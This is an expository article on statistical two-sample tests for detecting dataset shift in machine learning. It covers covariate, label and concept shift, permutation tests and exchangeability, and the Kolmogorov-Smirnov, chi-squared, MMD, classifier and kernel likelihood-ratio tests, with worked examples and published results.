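# Two-Sample Tests for Dataset Shift, and Why They Were Built Mainly for Supervised Learning

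## Dataset shift and the logic of a two-sample test

Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a machine learning model was trained on and the distribution of the data it receives in use. A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Such a test can check for dataset shift by comparing a sample of the training data with a sample of the data the deployed model now receives, without anyone having to label the new data. Most work on this idea concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that pair an input (an image, a patient's record) with a label (the object in the image, the diagnosis) and then predicts labels for new inputs.

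Such an alarm is useful because the model's own confidence is a poor substitute. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers to sort photographs into 25 broad categories, then tested them on subtypes of those categories that were absent from the training set. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, put 91.0% of the familiar subtypes in the right category but only 60.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Its average confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, fell from 93.4% to 82.3%. When Su and colleagues instead corrupted familiar photographs until accuracy had dropped by the same amount, confidence fell much further, by 18.6 points on average compared with 10.8 for the new subtypes.

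Letting a model abstain when it is unsure does not avoid this problem. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that as inputs moved further from the training data, abstention stopped separating easy inputs from hard ones, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently".

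### Kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. The source distribution $p(x,y)$ lies behind the training data, and the target distribution $q(x,y)$ lies behind the data met in use. Dataset shift means that $p$ and $q$ differ. Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways,

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

where the bar reads "given", and the usual kinds of shift correspond to changing one factor.

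Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Distribution shift* (Wong, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. In one place, people mostly photograph dogs outdoors and cats indoors; in another, cats are outdoors more often. The mix of pictures differs between the two places, but a given picture would have the same label in both.

Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained in August on chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the same model predicts pneumonia for 5% of the week's patients. An outbreak has made the disease more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray. Lipton and colleagues add that the true rate may well exceed 5%, because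 a model trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

In the remaining case, $p(y \mid x)$, the relation of label to input, changes. Many writers call this concept shift. A model trained on pre-vaccination patients to predict death from COVID-19 would badly overestimate the risk after vaccination, as *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out. Two patients with identical records, one from each period, have different chances of survival.

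These categories can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) constructs a case with one numerical input in which all positive examples lie in one interval and all negative examples lie in another, with no overlap. If positives become more common, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so this is label shift. But the input also determines the label exactly as before, so it is covariate shift too. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) goes further and argues that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate the two. An alarm based on inputs can therefore detect a change, but identifying the kind of shift usually takes outside knowledge, such as whether the label causes the input (as a disease causes symptoms) or the input causes the label.

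### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

A test that receives only inputs compares $p(x)$ with $q(x)$. How much this leaves out is clear from an identity that Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use to measure shifts. It relies on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of discrepancy that is zero only when two distributions coincide:

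$$\mathrm{KL}_{X,Y} = \mathrm{KL}_{X} + \mathrm{KL}_{Y \mid X}.$$

The total shift is the sum of the shift in the inputs, $\mathrm{KL}_X$, and the shift in how labels depend on inputs. Unlabelled data can test only the first term. Maia Polo and colleagues need labelled samples from both the source and the target to test the second.

A two-sample test on inputs can detect covariate shift, which is by definition a change in $p(x)$. It can detect label shift only indirectly. The input distribution is a mixture of the classes, $p(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, so changing the class proportions changes $p(x)$, provided the classes look different from one another. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ alone leaves $p(x)$ unchanged, so no test on inputs can detect it, however much data is available.

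Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, produced these cases deliberately on ten datasets. Their detector receives only unlabelled inputs from the target, as a two-sample test does, though it is not a classical one. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of shifted from unshifted batches. To change the relation between label and input, they swapped the class labels and left the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of the ten datasets AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. The exception was Covertype, where a flaw in how they sampled the batch had slightly changed the inputs too. When they changed the class proportions instead, the detector scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven datasets. It missed the change on two whose classes overlap so heavily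 that even a full change of proportions hardly alters the distribution of inputs. The tenth already gave a high score with no shift, so its result is weak evidence.

How much the blind spot matters depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that shifts in the inputs predominate in computer vision, where people label the same picture consistently, while changes in the relation between input and label are common in tabular data, because important variables are missing. Credit scoring is a plausible example of the latter. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common source of concept shift. After such a change, an applicant with the same income and debts may be a worse risk, even though the application form would look the same.

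### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

A statistical test measures evidence against a null hypothesis, which here is that source and target inputs have the same distribution, $H_0: p(x) = q(x)$. The tester chooses a test statistic, a number that tends to be large when the samples differ, such as the gap between their averages. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed. A small p-value means that a statistic this large would be rare without a shift. The p-value is not the probability that no shift has occurred, which also depends on how common shifts are.

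Before looking at the data, the tester also fixes a level, written $\alpha$ and commonly set at 0.05, and reports a shift whenever the p-value is at or below it. The false alarm rate is the probability of reporting a shift when there is none, and in a valid test it is at most $\alpha$. Power is the probability of reporting a shift when there is one, and it depends on the size and kind of the shift, the number of data points and the statistic. Because the level limits only false alarms, failing to detect a shift is weak evidence that nothing has changed, since the test may have had little power against the change that took place.

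### A permutation test by hand

Suppose each input is reduced to a single score. Three source inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and three target inputs score 4, 5 and 6, so their averages are 2 and 5, a gap of 3. To assess whether that gap is large, we can use a permutation test, which compares it with the gaps the same six scores would give if the labels "source" and "target" were assigned at random.

There are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways to split six numbers into a source group of three and a target group of three. For each split, we compute the absolute difference between the two group averages, which makes the test two-sided because a shift in either direction counts.

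| Gap between averages | Number of splits | p-value if this were the observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 2.33 | 2 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 1.67 | 4 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| 0.33 | 6 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

Only the observed split and its mirror image, which puts 4, 5 and 6 in the source group, give a gap as large as 3, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The samples do not overlap, yet the test does not reject the hypothesis of no shift at the 0.05 level. Replacing 4, 5 and 6 with 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 would not lower the p-value, because the observed split and its mirror image always make up at least 2 of the 20. With three points in each group, the two-sided test can never reject at the 0.05 level, so its false alarm rate and power are both zero.

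A fourth point on each side raises the number of splits to $\binom{8}{4} = 70$, and complete separation gives a p-value of 2/70 = 0.029. The next smallest p-value is 4/70 = 0.057, so the result is significant only when the two groups do not overlap. If source scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and target scores evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, a shift of half the range, the groups separate completely about 30% of the time, so the test has a power of about 0.30 against this shift.

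For realistic samples nobody lists every split, since a hundred points a side allow about $9 \times 10^{58}$. The computer draws $M$ random reshufflings instead, and the p-value becomes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reshufflings with a statistic at least as large as the observed one}}{1 + M}.$$

The added ones count the observed arrangement among the possibilities. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that without them the p-value could be exactly zero even when the null hypothesis holds. It adds that statisticians long left them out, which risked far too many false alarms.

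### Where exchangeability enters

The counting above assumes that all 20 splits are equally likely under the null hypothesis. This assumption is justified if the data points are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Points that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution, are exchangeable. If source and target are both i.i.d. samples and the null hypothesis is true, all six scores come from the same distribution, and the six values give no hint about which three came from the source.

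Angelopoulos and colleagues isolate this step in their proof that the test is valid. If the six numbers are held fixed and shuffled at random, the chance that the shuffled arrangement ranks among the most extreme 5% is at most 5%. This follows from counting and is true of any six numbers. Exchangeability means that the observed arrangement can be treated as a random shuffle, so the same 5% limit applies to it. Without exchangeability, the counting is still correct for random shuffles but no longer applies to the real data.

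Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two variables, each 0 or 1, that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. The variables are dependent, but swapping them does not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability rules out dependence tied to order, as in a moving robot's record, where neighbouring points resemble each other more than distant ones. Strictly speaking, the null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the pooled data are exchangeable. A small p-value is evidence against this, but it is evidence of a shift only if there is good reason to trust the sampling within each group.

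The guarantee on false alarms holds for any statistic, but power depends on the statistic chosen. For example, the difference between averages is nearly useless for detecting a target with the same average as the source but a wider spread, and other statistics detect that shift better.

### Single inputs and moments of change

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests one input at a time. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames it as a hypothesis test on a single sample, in which an input $x$ is called out-of-distribution if its score falls below a threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a permutation test can do this too, by treating the new input as a sample of one. The p-value then depends only on the input's rank among the reference points, so with 19 reference points the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05.

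The two tasks can give opposite answers. In the pneumonia example, every X-ray in January may look like some X-ray in the training set. A detector that examines images one by one may then flag nothing, while a comparison of whole samples can detect that one familiar type has become fifty times as common. On the other hand, a single corrupted scan among ten thousand good ones may endanger a patient but have no noticeable effect on a two-sample test. Rabanser and colleagues accept this limit for their own method, which compares distributions and does not decide whether any given input is in or out of distribution.

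Change-point detection concerns a series in time, and asks whether and when it changed. A two-sample test takes the boundary between its samples as given. The records of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospital staff of possible sepsis, illustrate the difference. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, lined up the alerts from 24 hospitals around each one's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, 9% of patients triggered an alert on a given day; three weeks after it, 21% did. Comparing those two weeks is a two-sample problem, because the first case supplies the boundary. Without that date, an analyst would have to search the weekly figures, which ran 9%, 11%, 15%, 21% and 23% from the week of the first case onward, for the point where the rise began. (Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and cancelled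 elective surgery had left a sicker mix of patients, so the rise does not prove that the model had become worse. At the University of Michigan it was nurses' complaints that led the hospital to pause the alerts.)

Searching over many possible boundaries makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance, so a valid method has to account for the search. Exchangeability is needed here too. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) proves its limit on false alarms for a series that is exchangeable when no change has occurred.

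### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the action might be a turn or a move forward, and the reward might be a point for each parcel delivered. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means looking for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. A trajectory is the record of states, actions and rewards over time, and an episode is one complete run, from a starting state to an end such as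 an empty battery.

The transition dynamics are the probabilities of the next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and action $a$, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The environment alone determines them, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, and the policy has no effect on them. The policy does affect how the agent moves from state to state. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the chance of going from $s$ to $s'$ is

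$$P^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Two robots with different policies can therefore leave quite different trajectories in the same, unchanged warehouse.

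## The test statistics: Kolmogorov-Smirnov, chi-squared, kernel and classifier tests

A permutation test limits false alarms with any statistic, so the choice of statistic mostly determines which shifts the test is likely to detect. Most work on dataset shift uses four kinds of test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares samples of a single numeric variable, the chi-squared test compares category counts, and kernel and classifier tests compare whole inputs with many dimensions. All four assume that data points are independent or at least exchangeable, and correlated data need modified versions.

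### Kolmogorov-Smirnov: the largest gap

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test takes one number per data point. For each sample it computes the empirical distribution function $F(z)$, the share of the sample at or below $z$. The statistic is the largest gap between the two functions:

$$D = \sup_z \left| F_{\text{source}}(z) - F_{\text{target}}(z) \right|.$$

If 70 of 100 source scores are at or below 2 but only 45 of 100 target scores are, the gap at 2 is 0.25, so $D$ is at least 0.25.

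Only the order of the pooled scores affects $D$, because stretching the axis moves both curves together. Under the null hypothesis $D$ therefore has the same distribution for any continuous data. For $n$ source and $m$ target points, Smirnov derived its large-sample limit in 1939, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give as

$$P\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{nm}{n+m}}\; D > x\right) \to 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{j-1} e^{-2j^2x^2}.$$

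For the values of $x$ that matter in testing, the first term makes up nearly the whole sum. Setting $2e^{-2x^2} = \alpha$ and solving for $x$ gives the rule in Wong's notes, which is to report a shift if

$$D > c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}, \qquad c(\alpha) = \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\alpha/2)}.$$

At level 0.05, $c$ is 1.36. With 100 points a side the square root is 0.141, so the gap must exceed about 0.19.

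The KS test is better at detecting a shift of the whole distribution than a change in its tails. Suppose the source scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, the largest gap between the true distribution functions is 0.20. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation doubles, the largest gap is only 0.16, even though the two distributions now overlap less. The wider distribution has more probability in both tails, but $D$ is the largest single gap, so it reflects only one of them. The Kuiper test, a variant of KS, adds together the largest gap in each direction. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) compared normal data with data from a heavier-tailed distribution that had the same mean and variance, and the Kuiper test did best of all the tests it tried.

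### Many dimensions, one at a time

Points with many dimensions have no natural order, so the KS test does not extend to them easily. Rabanser and colleagues instead run a separate KS test on each of $K$ dimensions. This creates a multiple testing problem. If nothing has changed, 32 independent tests at level 0.05 have an 81% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction reports a shift only if the smallest of the $K$ p-values is below $\alpha/K$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false alarm rate is at most $K \times \alpha/K = \alpha$, however the dimensions depend on one another. With 32 dimensions, each test runs at level 0.0016 and $c$ rises to 1.89. With 100 points in each sample, the gap in some dimension must then exceed about 0.27. Lowering this threshold to 0.19 again would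 take about 194 points in each sample. The threshold rises slowly as more dimensions are added. For the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32-pixel image, it is 0.34 with 100 points in each sample. The correction is stricter than necessary when dimensions are strongly correlated, because tests that nearly repeat one another add few false alarms.

A more serious weakness is that separate tests cannot detect a change in correlation alone. Suppose an input has two coordinates, each standard normal, that are independent in the source but have a correlation of 0.9 in the target. A scatter plot would show a round cloud for the source and a narrow diagonal band for the target. But each coordinate has the same distribution in both, so both null hypotheses are true, and the corrected test reports a shift at most 5% of the time, even with a million points.

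A KS test on the difference between the two coordinates can detect the shift, because that difference has a variance of 2 in the source and 0.2 in the target, which gives a KS gap of about 0.25. But finding such a combination requires either prior knowledge or a method that examines all the coordinates together.

### Chi-squared: comparing counts

The chi-squared test works on categorical data. In shift detection, the categories are often the classes a model predicts, which require no labels for the new data. For example, the test could compare a model's 50-50 split of 100 source inputs between two classes with its 65-35 split of 100 target inputs.

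| | Class A | Class B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Target | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Both | 115 | 85 | 200 |

If source and target had the same proportions, the best estimate of those proportions would come from the bottom row. Each sample should then contain about 57.5 inputs in class A and 42.5 in class B. The statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts $O$ and these expected counts $E$, each divided by the expected count:

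$$X^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = 2 \times \frac{7.5^2}{57.5} + 2 \times \frac{7.5^2}{42.5} \approx 4.6.$$

Under the null hypothesis, $X^2$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $C-1$ degrees of freedom, where $C$ is the number of classes. For two classes the threshold at level 0.05 is 3.84, so this result is significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. A split of 64 to 36 would still have been significant, but 63 to 37 would not. The test has modest power at this sample size. If the true proportions were 50% and 65%, it would detect the shift only a little more than half the time.

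The chi-squared approximation is poor when expected counts are small (below five per cell, by a common rule of thumb), and a permutation test is then safer. Adding classes also raises the threshold for significance. With ten classes it is 16.9, so a change that affects only two of them has to be much larger to reach significance.

The main limitation is that the counts do not reflect changes within a class that leave the predicted class the same. For example, if a model's average confidence in class A falls from 99% to 60%, it still predicts class A, and the counts stay the same.

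### Maximum mean discrepancy: comparing similarities

Kernel tests work on whole inputs. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that measures the similarity of two data points, and the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

It equals 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

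Gretton and colleagues define the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the largest difference between a function's average values on the two distributions, over all functions in a chosen class. The class must be rich enough to expose any difference between distributions. But if it contained every continuous function, some function would have a narrow spike at each source point and none at the target points, so any two finite samples would look different. The KS statistic is a special case of the MMD in which the functions have a limited total rise and fall. Kernel tests use weighted sums of kernels and limit the size of these functions to keep them smooth.

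For this class the maximum has a simple formula. With source points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and target points $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x'_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity between two different source points, and the second is the same average for the target. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a source point and a target point. If the distributions are the same, source points are as similar to target points as they are to each other, and the terms cancel on average. The first two terms leave out pairs with $i=j$ because every point has a similarity of 1 to itself, which would inflate the averages.

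If the source scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the target scores are 4, 5 and 6, with $\sigma = 2$, the average similarity is 0.79 within each group and 0.376 between the groups, so the estimate is $0.79 + 0.79 - 2 \times 0.376 \approx 0.83$. With source scores of 1, 3 and 5 and target scores of 2, 4 and 6, the estimate is $0.449 + 0.449 - 2 \times 0.603 \approx -0.31$. An unbiased estimate of a quantity near zero will sometimes be negative.

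With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle the test can detect any change in the inputs, including a change in correlation alone. Simpler kernels lack this property. Gretton and colleagues point out that a degree-two polynomial kernel cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but differently shaped tails.

In practice the bandwidth $\sigma$ matters a great deal. The MMD goes to zero if $\sigma$ is tiny, because every point then resembles only itself, and also if it is huge, because all points then look alike. Gretton and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample as a compromise. This median heuristic remains the usual default, although nobody has a general theory of when it works well.

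### Setting the threshold, and the cost

Unlike $D$, the MMD has a null distribution that depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so one table of thresholds can't cover every dataset. The standard solution is a permutation test, which calculates the similarity of every pair once, then repeatedly reassigns the points to source and target and recomputes the three averages. The similarities can be reused because the median bandwidth comes from the pooled data and stays the same under every reassignment.

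Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds for the MMD test that hold for any distribution, but their experiments show that these conservative thresholds can greatly reduce the test's power. In one experiment, they compared gene activity in healthy and tumour tissue, using 25 samples of each and 12,600 measurements per sample. The test missed the difference in only 1% of repetitions with a threshold from resampling the pooled data, but in every repetition with either of the distribution-free thresholds.

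The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. A thousand points a side give about two million pairs, and ten thousand give about 200 million. Gretton and colleagues propose a faster version that uses each point only once, in small separate groups, and averages the results. Its computing time grows in proportion to the sample size and it needs almost no memory, but it skips most of the comparisons. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested both versions on telling machine learning papers on Bayesian inference from papers on learning theory. With 138 test points, the full version had a power of 1.00 and the faster one 0.24. The faster version makes sense mainly when data are plentiful and computing time is limited.

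Random Fourier features also save time. The Gaussian kernel equals the average of $\cos(w \cdot (x-x'))$ over random vectors $w$ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sigma$ in each coordinate. The test draws $R$ such vectors and replaces each input $x$ with the $2R$ numbers $\cos(w \cdot x)$ and $\sin(w \cdot x)$. The squared distance between the source and target averages of these numbers, divided by $R$, approximates the squared MMD. The running time then grows with the number of points times $R$.

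It is harder to determine how many random features are enough. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) stresses that power depends crucially on the number of features, $R$, while most earlier theory examined how well the features approximate the kernel. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) proves that a refined kernel test keeps its theoretical optimality if $R$ is large enough. In its experiments, the approximation reduced power only slightly in most cases.

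### Why kernel tests lose power in high dimension

Kernel tests once had a reputation for working well in any number of dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, traced this partly to the choice of test problems. Suppose the source is a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions and the target differs only in its mean. One experiment might shift the mean by 1 in the first coordinate only, and another might shift it by 1 in every coordinate. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is half the squared distance between their means. It stays at 1/2 in the first experiment but is $d/2$ in the second, so the second problem gets easier as $d$ grows.

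Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison holds the divergence constant. When they did this, power fell at every bandwidth they tried as they added dimensions. The median heuristic gave the highest power for normal distributions, but larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

The decline follows from how distances behave in high dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, two source points have an average squared distance of 2,000. If the target mean differs by 1 in a single coordinate, the average squared distance between a source point and a target point is 2,001. The kernel depends only on distance, so it must detect a change of one part in two thousand amid the random variation of 999 unchanged coordinates. Reddi and colleagues think people were misled by the true result that the error in estimating the MMD does not grow with dimension. The MMD itself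 shrinks, so the same error makes a shift harder to detect.

Kernel tests can work on high-dimensional data. The test in the tissue experiment succeeded with 12,600 dimensions and 25 samples per group, plausibly because tumours differ from healthy tissue in many genes. A shift confined to a few of many dimensions is harder to detect.

### Classifier tests: can a model tell source from target?

A classifier test measures how well a classifier can tell source points from target points. In the version by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, the tester labels each source point 0 and each target point 1, shuffles the points, and splits them into a training set and a held-out set. A classifier learns to predict these labels from the training set, and the test statistic is its accuracy on the held-out set. If source and target have the same distribution, the inputs contain no information about their origin, so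 the classifier does no better than chance.

Under the null hypothesis, the number of correct answers among $n_{\text{te}}$ held-out points follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. Rabanser and colleagues use a two-sided test, which counts accuracy far above or below one half as evidence against the null. With 100 held-out points, 60 correct answers give a p-value of 0.057 and 61 give 0.035, so a score above one half must reach 61 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab count only accuracy above one half as evidence, so 59 is enough.

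The split is essential. A flexible classifier can memorise its training points, and would then score well on them even if source and target were identical. But every point used for training is one fewer for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab make the trade-off precise. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$, then

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}} - \tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right),$$

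where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At level 0.05, a classifier with 60% accuracy and 100 held-out points gives a power of about 0.64. A classifier with 55% accuracy needs 400 held-out points to do as well. Spending more data on training is worthwhile if it improves accuracy enough to make up for the smaller test.

The test's power also depends on the type of classifier. In the earlier example, where a normal score keeps its mean but doubles its standard deviation, the best possible rule assigns scores near the mean to the source and scores at both ends to the target. It is right 66% of the time, while a classifier restricted to a single cut-off is right at most 58% of the time. With 100 held-out points, the formula gives a power of 0.95 for the best rule and 0.48 for the single cut-off.

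Classifier tests give results that are easy to interpret. Most people understand an accuracy of 70% more readily than an MMD of 0.03, and the inputs that the classifier assigns most confidently to the target show where the distributions differ. Classifier tests can also be powerful. On five pairs of topics from machine learning papers, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's small neural network had a power of 1.00 every time, while the full MMD test ranged from 0.88 to 1.00.

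Accuracy is a crude measure, though. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the test cannot use the whole sample, which makes it unsuitable for small datasets, and that its statistic can take only a limited number of values, which reduces its power. Accuracy also counts a correct prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. A common refinement preserves the confidence information by comparing the classifier's average raw output on held-out source and target points. Accuracy can also mislead when the samples differ in size. If the source sample is nine times as large as the target sample, a classifier can be right 90% of the time by always predicting "source", without learning any difference between the two.

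### Learned kernels and representations

Kernel and classifier tests have become more similar. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) notes that the power of an MMD test depends strongly on the kernel and on how the data are represented, and most recent methods learn one or both. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) explains that the tester can treat the learned statistic as fixed if the learning and the test use separate parts of the data. The usual thresholds then remain valid.

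The best-known example is the deep-kernel test, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It passes each input through a neural network $\phi$ before measuring similarity:

$$k(x,x') = \left[(1-\lambda)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(x')) + \lambda\right] q(x,x').$$

Here $\kappa$ and $q$ are simple kernels such as the Gaussian, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor $q$ compares the original inputs, so the test can still respond to differences that the network discards. Training maximizes the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, because a large statistic is of little use in a test if it varies too much from sample to sample.

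The deep-kernel test still uses part of the data for training, which leaves less for the test itself. Tian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing*, recover some of this loss. They first use all the data, without marking which points are source and which are target, to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it. They then train a classifier or deep kernel on the compressed data from the training set, and run a permutation test on the rest. Training the autoencoder on all the data does not raise the false alarm rate, because swapping which points are marked source and target would not change the autoencoder.

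Tian and colleagues tried to distinguish real images from images produced by a generative model, using MNIST handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. The table gives the power of three tests before and after adding the autoencoder. MMD-FUSE, which combines many fixed kernels and doesn't require splitting the data, is included for comparison.

| Test | MNIST, 200 images a side | ImageNet, 200 a side | ImageNet, 800 a side |
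|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 0.18 → 0.26 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Classifier raw output | 0.25 → 0.49 | 0.15 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.75 |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 0.29 → 0.42 | 0.21 → 0.33 | 0.78 → 0.89 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.79 |

The autoencoder helped in every case, most of all when the test used classifier outputs instead of accuracy and data were scarce. Even with the autoencoder, the split test based on accuracy still did worse than MMD-FUSE in all three columns.

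Using unlabeled data can also reduce a classifier test's power. Tian and colleagues tried standard semi-supervised methods, some of which assign provisional source or target labels to the held-out points and train on those. On one synthetic problem with 4,000 points, a combination of such methods cut the test's power from 0.97 to 0.58. Source and target usually overlap so much in these problems that the provisional labels are often wrong.

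Several methods from 2026 change how the statistic is learned. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* fits a generative model to each sample and builds the statistic from the two models, whereas earlier methods trained a model to tell the samples apart. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* reports that, on one of its benchmarks, its test consistently beat other data-splitting methods, including deep kernels and classifiers. *A Semi-Supervised Kernel Two-Sample Test* uses extra unlabelled data to reduce the variance of a kernel statistic without changing its mean. It proves that, in large samples and with good enough estimates, the extra data never lowers the test's power.

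### Kernel likelihood-ratio tests

*Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (Santoro and Panaretos, 2025) keeps the kernel simple and changes the statistic instead. A kernel implicitly turns each input into a long list of features, and the MMD compares only the averages of these features. The paper's test also compares their covariances, which describe how the features vary together. It represents each sample by a normal distribution with the same feature averages and covariances, then measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two normal distributions. A small constant $\gamma$ added to the covariances keeps the calculation stable. As $\gamma$ shrinks to zero, the true divergence stays at zero if source and target are the same and goes to infinity if they differ at all.

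The gain is largest for changes in correlation. In one experiment, each input had 500 standard normal coordinates, and the correlation between every pair rose from 0.5 in the source to 0.6 in the target. With 100 points from each, an MMD test that combines several bandwidths detected the shift 4% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate. The likelihood-ratio test detected it 72% of the time, and a variant that leaves out the feature averages detected it 94% of the time. An MMD test can in principle detect any shift, but at realistic sample sizes it may miss changes in correlation as often as separate KS tests do.

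Two further experiments, also with 100 points per sample, varied the number of dimensions. One raised the mean by 1 in two coordinates, and the other tripled the variance in five.

| Dimensions | Mean shift: MMD | Mean shift: likelihood ratio | Variance shift: MMD | Variance shift: likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
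| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| 1,500 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

For the variance shift, the new test mostly avoids the decline in power that Reddi and colleagues described. But its power declines almost as fast as the MMD's for the mean shift, so a small mean shift in a few of many coordinates is still hard to detect.

Santoro and Panaretos also compared CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a later set designed to match it. With 1,000 images from each set, the likelihood-ratio test had a power of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the MMD test. But an existing variant of the MMD test, which rescales the difference in averages by the covariance, reached 0.78, so it already provided most of the improvement on these images.

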